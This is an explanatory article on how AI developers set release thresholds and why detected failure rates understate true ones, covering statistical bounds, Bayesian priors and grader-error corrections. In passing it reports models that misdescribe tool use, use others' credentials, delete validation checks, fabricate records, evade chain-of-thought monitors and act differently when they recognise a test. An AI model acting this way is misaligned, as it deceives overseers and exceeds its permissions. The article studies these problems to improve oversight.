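# Setting AI release thresholds when testing and monitoring miss rare or hidden failures

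## Release thresholds and the failures a detected rate leaves out

A release threshold is a limit that a measured quantity must meet before an AI developer releases a model, widens access to it or lifts a restriction on it. Most models subject to these thresholds are large language models, which answer questions, write code and increasingly work on a computer for hours at a time as "agents". Developers cannot test a model in every situation its users will create, so they run it on a sample of tasks, count the harmful outputs and decide partly from that count whether to go ahead.

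In the simplest form of the rule, a developer gives a candidate model a million test tasks, and an automatic checker flags the outputs it classifies as harmful. If the checker flags fewer than 50 outputs per million tasks, the developer releases the model; otherwise, the developer trains it further. The developer can also apply the rule later, for example by letting an agent act without human approval after its rate of flagged outputs has stayed under the limit for a month of live use.

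Unlike a limit on flagged outputs, which concerns how often a model does something harmful, a capability threshold concerns what the model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, sets levels of capability that would meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. The company commits to not deploying a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

Actual release decisions are less tidy than either. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before public release. In September 2026 the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and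 on how it described its work to users. She referred to a "bar" but gave no figure. In a post on measuring alignment (how reliably a model behaves as intended), OpenAI says it bases its decisions on training observations, internal use and adversarial testing as well as test scores. A single numerical threshold is therefore a simplification, but any decision that relies on having looked for failures and found few has the same weaknesses, which are easiest to see in the simple case.

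### Why developers like a number

Once a developer has built the tests and the checker, running them on the next model takes little more than computing time. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) argues this for a method that replays past user conversations with a new model in place of the old one. Developers build the infrastructure once and can then extend coverage by using more computing power, whereas hand-built tests need new labour for each new kind of failure.

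Rates can also be compared across models. OpenAI keeps fixed sets of test tasks and tracks the results from one generation to the next, which shows whether a known problem has returned. A limit set in advance is also hard to dispute. If the agreed limit is 50 and the test result is 70, the people who want to launch have to contest the measurement or openly change the rule.

These are real advantages. They all depend on the number keeping a steady relation to the harm that users will meet.

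### The true rate and the detected rate

The true rate is the share of outputs or tasks in real use that are harmful, whether or not anyone notices. The detected rate is the share that tests or monitors flag as harmful. A gate can use only the detected rate, because nobody observes the true rate directly.

A grader is the person, classifier (a program trained to sort outputs into categories) or language model that judges whether an output is harmful. A grader that runs on live activity is called a monitor. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, which machine-learning papers also call recall or the true positive rate. A real failure that it does not flag is a false negative. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags.

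When failures are rare, even a tiny false positive rate can matter. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless output in 100,000 adds ten flags per million outputs, a fifth of what a gate of 50 per million allows. The next example assumes no false positives, so only missed failures distort the count.

Suppose a model fails in 100 of every million real uses. Forty of those failures arise only in situations that the tests do not reproduce, such as a long session with a particular tool or a file format nobody thought to include. The tests can reproduce the conditions for the other 60, but the grader recognises only 75% of them, so it flags 45 and misses 15. Even if everyone counts honestly and correctly, a release threshold of 50 detected failures per million would pass this model, whose true rate is 100.

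The same arithmetic undermines comparisons between models. All the figures in this table are invented, and the gate stands at 50 in each row.

| Case | True rate per million | Failures the tests can reproduce | Sensitivity of the grader | Detected rate per million | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 60 | 75% | 45 | Passes |
| Model with no failures outside the tested situations | 60 | 60 | 75% | 45 | Passes |
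| Model whose failures are harder to recognise | 100 | 60 | 50% | 30 | Passes |
| Original model with a better grader | 100 | 60 | 90% | 54 | Fails |

The original model and the model with a true rate of 60 have the same detected rate. The model whose failures are harder to recognise appears a third safer than the original, although it does just as much harm. In the last row, improving the grader turns a pass into a fail even though the model hasn't changed. If release depends on the detected rate alone, a team under deadline therefore has some reason not to improve its grader.

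Sensitivity may change between model generations. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's published account of its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model performed much like its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. thezvi concludes that similar scores therefore mean alignment has worsened. That follows only if the graders behind those scores became less sensitive or the model behaved better under test than it would elsewhere. OpenAI's findings make both plausible but don't establish either.

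### Three ways a failure escapes

The simplest reason testing misses a failure is that it never occurs in the sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. In the example above, failures that the tests can reproduce occur 60 times per million tasks. A run of 10,000 tasks would contain 0.6 of them on average, and about 55% of such runs would contain none. A run with no failures still puts an upper bound on the rate, but that bound can be far above zero.

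Much larger tests can detect rarer failures, but they can still miss the rarest ones. OpenAI says that its replay method, in experiments covering about 1.3 million conversations, could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the accompanying technical paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have roughly a one in ten chance of containing it.

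A grader can also review a failure without recognising it. Williams and colleagues used a language model as the grader and caution that their reported rates come from a measurement procedure that may be imperfect. Deception is especially hard to detect, because catching it often depends on the graded model's written reasoning revealing its intent. They also tested a prediction that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic more often than about three times in 100,000. For this test, they explicitly assumed that their audit would find every new type that appeared at least ten times in the roughly 700,000 items they sampled. Their evidence for the audit's sensitivity, which they call limited, was that it would have caught one earlier and fairly common misbehaviour. They deserve credit for stating this assumption, since most reports of finding nothing new make it without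 saying so.

Live monitoring has the same difficulty. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, OpenAI ran a monitor for five months over tens of millions of its employees' coding sessions with AI agents. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for signs such as coherent scheming. This could mean that there was no scheming or that the monitor could not recognise it. The monitor did flag every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is good evidence that it catches failures a person would notice, but this check cannot reveal failures that both the employees and the monitor missed.

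Finally, a detected rate leaves out failures that the model does not show during testing. The trigger may be missing from the test tasks, the test environment may differ from the live one, or the model may recognise the test and act differently (evaluation awareness). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. The company paused access while it built new tests and monitoring.

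One behaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Their simulation predicted a rate of 17 per million responses for GPT-5.4, but the rate in real use was 352 per million, about 21 times higher. They graded simulated and real responses the same way, so a change of grader cannot explain the gap. They attribute it mainly to differences between the simulated and live environments. The model would have passed a release threshold of 50 per million on the forecast and failed it on live traffic. This was the largest forecast error among 20 categories, and most forecasts were much closer.

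Tests can also overstate failures. OpenAI found in a recent study that models that tend to reason about their overseers heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

### Rare failures and hidden failures

A rare failure happens so seldom that a test of ordinary size probably won't produce it. A hidden failure goes undetected because the test doesn't include its trigger, evaluators don't recognise its signs, or the model behaves differently when tested. Running more of the same test makes a rare failure more likely to appear but may still miss a hidden one.

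A large enough test will eventually reveal a rare failure if the pool includes the situations where it occurs and the grader knows what to look for, but more testing does not reveal hidden failures. Suppose the developer in the worked example raises the test from one million tasks to ten million. The expected number of flags rises from 45 to 450, which is still 45 per million. The random error in the estimate falls from about 15% to about 5%, but the test still misses the other 55 failures per million.

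The line between rare and hidden failures is not always sharp. A grader that misses a quarter of failures at random will still flag some instances of any common type, so the developer learns that the problem exists but underestimates its size, but a grader that cannot recognise the type will miss it however large the sample. A failure may also be both rare and hidden. Williams and colleagues suggest finding rare failures by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the skew, but they concede that this would not be enough where a new model's abilities create a danger that old conversations do not bring out.

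Hidden failures require a different kind of test. OpenAI describes giving AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour by altering tasks and environments and adapting to what the model does. These searches have found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that blocked them and fabricated replacement records. Such a search shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use, because the search deliberately seeks out unusual conditions. Its findings are therefore hard to use in a release threshold based on a failure rate.

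Developers can also set limits on the conditions that let failures go undetected. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports proposals from September 2026 that include high-recall live monitoring and blocking thresholds tied to whether a model recognises tests. The proposals cover one phase of training and do not address deployment.

How much the missed failures matter depends on the harm they cause. If they are clumsy or mildly offensive answers, a true rate of 100 instead of 45 is a nuisance. Users complain, and the developer measures again on live traffic and corrects the model. If the harm is severe and irreversible, the first occurrence may be the loss the release threshold was meant to prevent. OpenAI acknowledges that some failures are too consequential to risk in deployment, which rules out learning their rate by releasing the model and watching.

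Because a single failure can be catastrophic for high-stakes risks, Jones and colleagues consider the probability that at least one output in the whole deployment shows the dangerous behaviour. If each use fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure over n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the exposure, the number of uses a model will have in a given stage of deployment. A failure that occurs on average once in ten million uses is 500 times rarer than a release threshold of 50 per million, yet the chance of at least one occurrence is about 63% over ten million uses and above 99.9% over a hundred million.

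An overall sensitivity figure can hide the fact that a grader misses the most serious failures. Suppose that, of the 60 failures per million that the tests can reproduce, 59 are minor and one is an agent's covert sabotage of a safety system. If the grader recognises 45 of the minor failures but never the sabotage, its sensitivity is still 75% and the detected rate is still 45 per million. There is some reason to expect graders to miss sabotage in this way, because concealment helps make it both dangerous and hard to grade. A developer that measures sensitivity on everyday failures may therefore learn very little about how well the grader detects the failures it most needs to catch.

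The size of these gaps in practice is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one. Statistical theory limits what a test that finds no failures can establish, and how far a count of detected failures can be corrected when the test's sensitivity is known. Researchers have also tried to forecast failures too rare to observe, planted failures in models to see whether testers find them, and compared models' behaviour under test with their behaviour in real use. Past releases provide further cases in which missed failures were later discovered.

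## What a test run without failures shows about rare failures

Suppose for now that the grader makes no mistakes and that the developer picks test tasks at random from real use. The detected failure rate can then differ from the true rate only because of which tasks happened to be picked, so the developer can calculate exactly what a run with no failures shows.

### The rule of three

If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

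(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the reasoning to doctors in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

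A developer that sees no failures in 10,000 tests can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, that is up to 30,000 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

The same approach works when the test does produce a few failures. To find the bound after k failures, one looks for the p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures in n tests is 5%:

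Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

This is the exact binomial or Clopper-Pearson bound, after the statisticians who published it in 1934. For 10,000 tests it gives these values:

| Failures in 10,000 tests | 95% upper confidence bound | Failures a day at 100 million uses, if the true rate equals the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 per 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 per 10,000 | 47,000 |
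| 3 | 7.8 per 10,000 | 78,000 |
| 10 | 17.0 per 10,000 | 170,000 |

Software packages often report a two-sided interval, with 2.5% at each end. That raises the bound for zero failures from 3/n to about 3.7/n, so anyone publishing a bound needs to state which version it is.

For the release threshold of 50 per million in the earlier example, a developer would need about 60,000 clean tests to put the bound under the limit, or about 95,000 tests if one of them fails. Both are feasible for short conversations, but much rarer failures are harder to test for. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two hypotheses about a model, one with twice the failure rate of the other, and calculates how far a clean run should shift the odds between them. Suppose the test has 520 prompts, as in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. If the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1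 in 200, a clean run is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it is only 1.3 times as likely. Even 100,000 clean tests shift the odds by less than a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000.

Observing a failure provides stronger evidence about a rare failure rate than a run without one. If the rate is either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 200,000, a run of 520 prompts without a failure leaves the odds between the two almost unchanged, while a single failure nearly doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms, but that for the rarest ones the field should look for other kinds of evidence rather than larger benchmarks.

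### Lessons from aircraft and reactor software

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a program that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. If a program just met that requirement, engineers testing a single copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, for its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would cut the average wait to 114 years, and one failure would still give only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

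Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined "reliability growth" models as a possible shortcut. These models use the history of bugs found and fixed to predict how reliable the repaired program is. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

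The argument applies only partly to language models. The flight program handles ten inputs a second, and engineers cannot test it much faster than it runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a system that receives one input a month would take just 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. A chatbot developer can run millions of short conversations in parallel, and 50 failures per million is a far looser requirement than the one for flight control. But an agent may work for hours on one task, and for some harms even one occurrence in a hundred million uses would be too many. The argument applies fully in these cases. Butler and Finelli also point out that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it, which is also a problem when people have to read an agent's logs.

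Another way to claim a very low failure rate is to combine safeguards. If a model misbehaves in one task in 10,000 and a separate filter fails in one task in 10,000, both will fail together once in 100 million tasks only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue that establishing independence at such low rates would take at least as much testing as measuring the joint failures directly. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. One reason, described in later work on such programs, is that some inputs are hard for every version.

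If the developer doesn't assume that two components fail independently, it can still combine their clean tests into one total. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound of this type from earlier work. If harm occurs only when both components fail, and each has passed 10,000 tests without failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is 3 in 20,000. Multiplying the two components' separate bounds, which requires independence, would have given 9 in 100 million, more than a thousand times lower.

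Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the same problem through the software's future performance. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, how likely is it to run for a further time t? They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, and gave every value of λ equal weight before the test. After the clean run, the weight on each value becomes t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival, e^(−λt), over those weights gives

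P(no failure for a further t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

By this reasoning, a model that has completed 10,000 tasks without failure has about an even chance of completing as many again without failure, and roughly a 1 in 11 chance of completing another 100,000 without failure.

This result rests on the assumption that every possible failure rate deserves equal weight, so it is a little too strong to say, as people often do, that it follows from a clean run if one knows nothing else. Littlewood and Strigini admit that the assumption is rather unrealistic. They adopted it because the more usual way of representing ignorance gives no usable prediction when the test has produced no failures.

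Their second example matters more, I think it is fair to say, for anyone who has real prior beliefs.

Suppose software must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but it has been tested for only 1,000 hours, with no failures. Anyone who accepts after the test that the software meets the requirement must have believed almost as much beforehand. In one case that Littlewood and Strigini work through, the probability of surviving a million hours was already 46% before the test, so the test added very little.

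### What prior knowledge can add

The rule of three means that a model with a true failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not give the probability that the model is safe. Getting a probability for the failure rate itself requires a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a prior (a distribution of belief over the possible rates) and updates it on the test results. The prior can include evidence from outside the test, such as the record of earlier models.

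For one convenient family of priors, the rule of three becomes 3/(n + b), where n is the number of real tests and b acts like a number of extra tests without failures. Browne discusses this formula in a comment on *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. A developer with 10,000 real tests would need prior knowledge equivalent to nearly three million more to reach a bound of one in a million.

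Supposedly neutral priors can also give different bounds. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives a bound of 3.0 per 10,000, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1.9. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to such priors partly because they can conflict, and recommends putting all the available information into the prior because "it is better to be candid than conservative". This advice is sensible for an analyst with no stake in the answer, but riskier when the people supplying the prior also want to launch the product.

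Conservative Bayesian inference restricts what they can claim. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method then finds, among all the priors consistent with those beliefs, the one that gives the least favourable result. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an assessor who is 75% confident, before testing, that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and who needs to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. The assessor says nothing about how the remaining 25% is spread. The worst case puts the 75% exactly at 1 in 100,000 and the rest just above 1 in 10,000, where an unacceptable system has the best chance of passing. Writing θ for the prior confidence, ε for the lower rate and b for the required one, the confidence after n clean, independent tests is

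θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The assessor needs about 20,500 failure-free tests to reach 95% confidence when θ is 75%, about 33,000 when it is 50%, and about 57,000 when it is 10%. The rule of three requires 30,000. Justified prior confidence can therefore reduce the testing needed, but not by orders of magnitude unless the assessor was nearly certain to begin with.

The worst-case prior also depends on the claim being assessed. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the lowest probability that software will handle its next m demands without failure. The prior that produces this probability differs from the one that is worst for a bound on the failure rate, so an assessor cannot use the same pessimistic prior for every claim.

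A developer might justify the 75% figure by pointing to earlier models that it built in the same way and that turned out well. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the success rate, n successes in n attempts give an expected probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed, so five good models would support a figure of about 86%. This assumes that the new model resembles the old ones in every respect that matters, and Littlewood and Strigini, who also considered this argument, knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. The assumption is especially doubtful for language models, since OpenAI found new kinds of failure when it first used a model built for longer tasks.

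### When the tests break the assumptions

These calculations treat each test as an independent draw from real use. Test sets for language models often contain many near-copies of the same prompt, and a model that handles one wording safely will probably handle the others safely. Counting them separately makes the bound too low. If 10,000 prompts consist of 500 situations in 20 wordings each, and the wording makes no difference to the outcome, the developer has effectively run 500 tests. The bound is then 6 per 1,000 instead of 3 per 10,000, or 20 times higher. If the wording matters somewhat, the bound is between those two figures.

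When a test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate depends on what researchers choose to count. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms in 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9%. Splitting the same data by operating condition gives none in 54, which lowers the bound to 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components, the more cautious choice.

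Developers' published results can be harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected zero or near-zero results from several companies. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while one Anthropic result counted tasks, each with 30 attempts. Neither count can be used directly as the number of independent trials in the rule of three. Repeated attempts at one prompt help estimate its elicitation probability, which forecasting methods use, but they reveal little about other prompts. A reported 0% without the number of tests is even less useful, because it may be rounded.

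Correlation between tests can weaken the bound, and it can also cause more clean tests to eventually reduce confidence in the system. This can happen if the assessor gives any weight to the extreme case where every test has the same outcome as the one before. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao show that in this case a system that fails at a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing the whole series, however long it is.

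More tests without a failure can eventually lower confidence in a system. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 75% chance that a system fails once in 100,000 tests and a 20% chance that it fails slightly more than once in 10,000, with independent tests in both cases. The other 5% is the chance that it fails at the higher rate but its tests are so alike that they all pass or all fail together. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence in the lower failure rate rises to about 90% at 35,000 tests, then falls to 85% at 100,000 and 43% at 300,000. Even a system with the lower rate should fail about three times in 300,000 tests, so flawed testing has become a better explanation for the clean record. Salako and Zhao mention such flaws as tests that are easier than real use and checkers that miss errors. They find that confidence does not decline this way if the assessor allows that the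 software may have no faults, but that assumption is not plausible for a language model.

Test prompts that differ from real ones can bias the bound in either direction. A set full of hostile requests will probably overstate the failure rate in ordinary use and make the bound too pessimistic, while easy or tidy requests make it too optimistic. The test gives no bound for situations it leaves out. Suppose 10,000 clean tests represent 99.9% of real use perfectly and the remaining 0.1% not at all. In the worst case, the model fails every time in that remainder, and the overall bound rises from 3 to about 13 per 10,000. Running more tests of the same kind cannot bring it below 10 per 10,000.

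Developers are especially tempted to retest after each fix because a zero-failure test rejects many models that meet the limit. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) shows that if the limit is 1 failure in 100 trials and acceptance requires 299 trials in a row without a failure, a process with a true failure rate of 1 in 200 passes only 22% of the time.

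If the developer trains the model on the prompts it failed and then reruns the same test, the bound is far too optimistic, because the prompts no longer represent situations the model hasn't seen. Fresh prompts solve that problem, but the count of clean tests has to restart from zero. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a bad fix can introduce a new fault of any size, and that only a long clean run afterwards can rule this out. Salako and Zhao describe the same practice in assessments of nuclear protection systems, where engineers repair the system after a failure and begin a new sequence of tests.

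Repeated attempts make the bound too optimistic even with fresh prompts. If none of the fixes works and every version has a failure rate exactly at the limit, each version has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten passes is 40%. A developer that plans for up to ten attempts can compensate by allowing each a 0.5% chance of a false pass, which raises the bound from 3/n to about 5.3/n. For a limit of 50 per million, each attempt would then need 106,000 clean tests instead of 60,000.

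Stopping when the result looks good does not invalidate the upper bound of 3/n, as long as the run has had no failures since it began. The bound falls below the true rate p only if the run reaches about 3/p tests without a failure, and the chance of that is 5% whatever the developer's reason for stopping. Stopping early only makes the bound looser. In a simulation on the blog Decision Science News that stopped testing halfway to the first defect, almost all the upper bounds were above the true rate.

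Once failures have occurred, choosing when to stop testing makes the bound too optimistic. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 50 failures per million and plans to pass a model that has no failures in 60,000 tests. If there are any, it continues to 95,000 tests and accepts one failure, and if there are more, it continues to 126,000 and accepts two. Each rule on its own has a 5% chance of passing a model whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit. Used in sequence, the three rules pass that model about 9.4% of the time, and adding more extensions would raise that figure. To keep the error at 5%, the developer has to fix the number of tests and permitted failures in advance, or set a stricter standard at each point where it might stop.

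## Correcting a detected rate for failures the detector misses

The rule of three assumes that the grader recognises every failure. Real graders miss some failures and flag some harmless outputs, so the developer has to estimate the number of failures from the number of flags. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and their standard formula also applies to graders.

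### Working back from flags to failures

Let p be the true rate, s the grader's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. Failures make up a share p of all outputs, and the grader flags a share s of them. Harmless outputs make up the other 1 − p, and the grader flags a share f of those. The detected rate d is the sum:

d = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (d − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in a 1978 paper on disease screening. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a health survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for those error rates gives an estimated true prevalence of 2.4%,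 so more than half of the positive results were probably false.

The standard error of that estimate is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. If the test had wrongly flagged two of them instead of one, the corrected prevalence would have been below zero. AI developers should expect the same problem when failures are rare, because a small error in f can then be larger than the real failure rate.

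Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the estimator to language models that grade other models' answers. They show that the raw count can be too high or too low. For failures, the detected rate is too high when the true rate is below f / (f + 1 − s), because false alarms then outnumber missed failures, and too low when the true rate is above it. For a grader with 70% sensitivity and a 0.2% false positive rate, the two errors cancel at a true rate of about 0.66%.

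The correction cannot account for failures that never occurred in the test. In the earlier example of 45 flags per million tasks, the formula gives 45 / 0.75 = 60, the number of failures the tests could reproduce, rather than the true 100.

### A release threshold for flagged outputs

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same relation to set a threshold. If α is the highest acceptable true rate, the flagged rate has to stay under

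FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

where TPR is the grader's sensitivity and FPR is its false positive rate.

Suppose the target failure rate is 0.1%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. The flagged rate must then stay under about 0.27%. In a million outputs, a model exactly at the target produces 1,000 failures. The grader flags 700 of them, along with 1,998 harmless outputs.

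Suppose the developer measured the 70% catch rate on familiar failures, and the grader catches only 20% of the kind that matters. A model with about 3,525 failures per million would produce the same total of 2,698 flags, of which 705 would be real. Its true failure rate would be about 0.35%, more than three times the target, but the developer could not distinguish it from the acceptable model by the flag count.

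Developers don't know a grader's error rates in advance, so Feng and colleagues estimate them from a calibration set, a small sample of outputs that both people and the grader have labelled. The grader alone then labels a much larger sample. In their simulations the two samples contained 100 and 10,000 outputs. Because estimates from 100 labels are rough, the method lowers the limit by a safety margin. For a 5% risk of passing an unacceptable model, the margin is

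1.645 × √[ d(1 − d)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ]

Here d is the limit before the margin, n is the number of outputs that only the grader labels, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the calibration set.

Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of passing a model whose true failure rate is at or above α is at most 5% plus an error term, which shrinks with the square root of each of the three sample sizes. They call this strict control of the risk, which is somewhat generous, since the theorem gives no size for the error term and the term shrinks slowly when the calibration set contains few failures. They acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds as a possible remedy.

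They tested the method on two collections of online comments and on SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe, repeating each test 1,000 times with fresh samples. The method kept the rate of wrongful passes to about 5%. With a good grader, it also passed acceptable models more often than a test based on the human labels alone, but with a poor grader, the labels-only test did better. The limits in these experiments were never below 1%, so the results provide little evidence about a threshold of 50 per million.

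A small calibration set can still mislead. In one run that Feng and colleagues describe, a classifier of hateful tweets had an error rate of 41%, above the limit of 30%. In the calibration set of 25 tweets, the grader caught all eight of the classifier's errors but also flagged nine of the 17 correct answers. This gave an estimated false positive rate of 53% and raised the flag limit to 67%. The grader flagged 45% of the large sample, so the classifier passed.

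That run also shows a weakness in the margin. If a grader catches every known failure in the calibration set, TPR(1 − TPR) is zero, so the formula includes no uncertainty about sensitivity. But catching eight failures out of eight is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a sensitivity as low as 69%.

For failures as rare as the 0.1% target, the formula requires a lot of labelling. Suppose the grader labels a million outputs, and the calibration set has 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless outputs. The margin lowers the flag limit from 0.27% to just under 0.2%, which is below the grader's false positive rate, so a model with no failures would be rejected more often than it passed. With 100,000 harmless outputs in the calibration set, the limit rises to 0.244%, and the same model would usually pass.

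Having people check every flag removes most of this problem. In the example, that means reading about 2,700 outputs. The developer then estimates the total number of failures by dividing the number of confirmed failures by the sensitivity, and the false positive rate no longer affects the result. Sensitivity is harder to estimate. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, people would have to label about 100,000 randomly sampled outputs to find 100 failures. Developers therefore have good reason to measure sensitivity on failures from past incidents or deliberate attacks instead, although these may differ from the failures the model will produce in use.

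Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use constrained maximum likelihood to try to get more from a small number of human labels. They estimate the true rate and the grader's two error rates together, choosing the combination that makes the observed human and grader labels most probable while keeping the error rates within set bounds. In principle the bounds could come from outside knowledge, which would reduce the need for new labels. But in the published experiments they come from the same human-labelled sample, so the method still depends on it.

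The gains are modest. Mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, fell by up to about 9% compared with competing methods. It fell by up to about 30% in a version that makes separate estimates for outputs graded with higher and lower confidence. The gains were largest where labels were scarcest. But if the bounds are wrong, the estimate can have an error that more data won't remove.

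Shen and colleagues also show that when failures are rare, an error in the false positive rate distorts the estimated true rate far more than an equally large error in sensitivity. At a true rate of 0.1%, the effect is about 1,000 times as large. In the worked example, if the false positive rate were 0.1% instead of 0.2%, a model at the flag limit would have a true rate of 0.24%. That error of 0.1 percentage points adds more than half as much to the true rate as the drop in sensitivity from 70% to 20%. However, sensitivity can easily be wrong by tens of percentage points, and checking the flags by hand does not correct that error.

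### How many harmful outputs graders catch

Several recent studies have compared language-model graders with human labels. *SARSteer* (2025) did so for models that take spoken input, and *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) for agents that keep a memory of earlier work. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) examined attacks that vary a request's language and the time period in which it is set. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) included responses to benign prompts, where any harm tends to be subtle. The table gives their results as sensitivities, some of them calculated from the published error rates.

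| Study | Outputs graded | Harmful, by human label | Flagged by the grader | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | Agents using memory | 177 | 175 | 99% |
| *SARSteer* | Models with spoken input | 186 | 183 | 98% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | Agents without memory | 83 | 79 | 95% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | Responses to attacks | About 195 | About 169 | 87% |
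| *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* | Responses to benign prompts | About 45 | About 26 | 58% |

A published false negative rate may be a share of all responses rather than of the harmful ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* gives a rate of 9.6%, which is 26 missed failures out of all 270 responses. The grader missed about 13% of the harmful responses. When failures are rare, dividing by all responses would make almost any grader look excellent. In the worked example, a grader that misses 300 of 1,000 failures in a million outputs would have a "false negative rate" of 0.03% instead of 30%.

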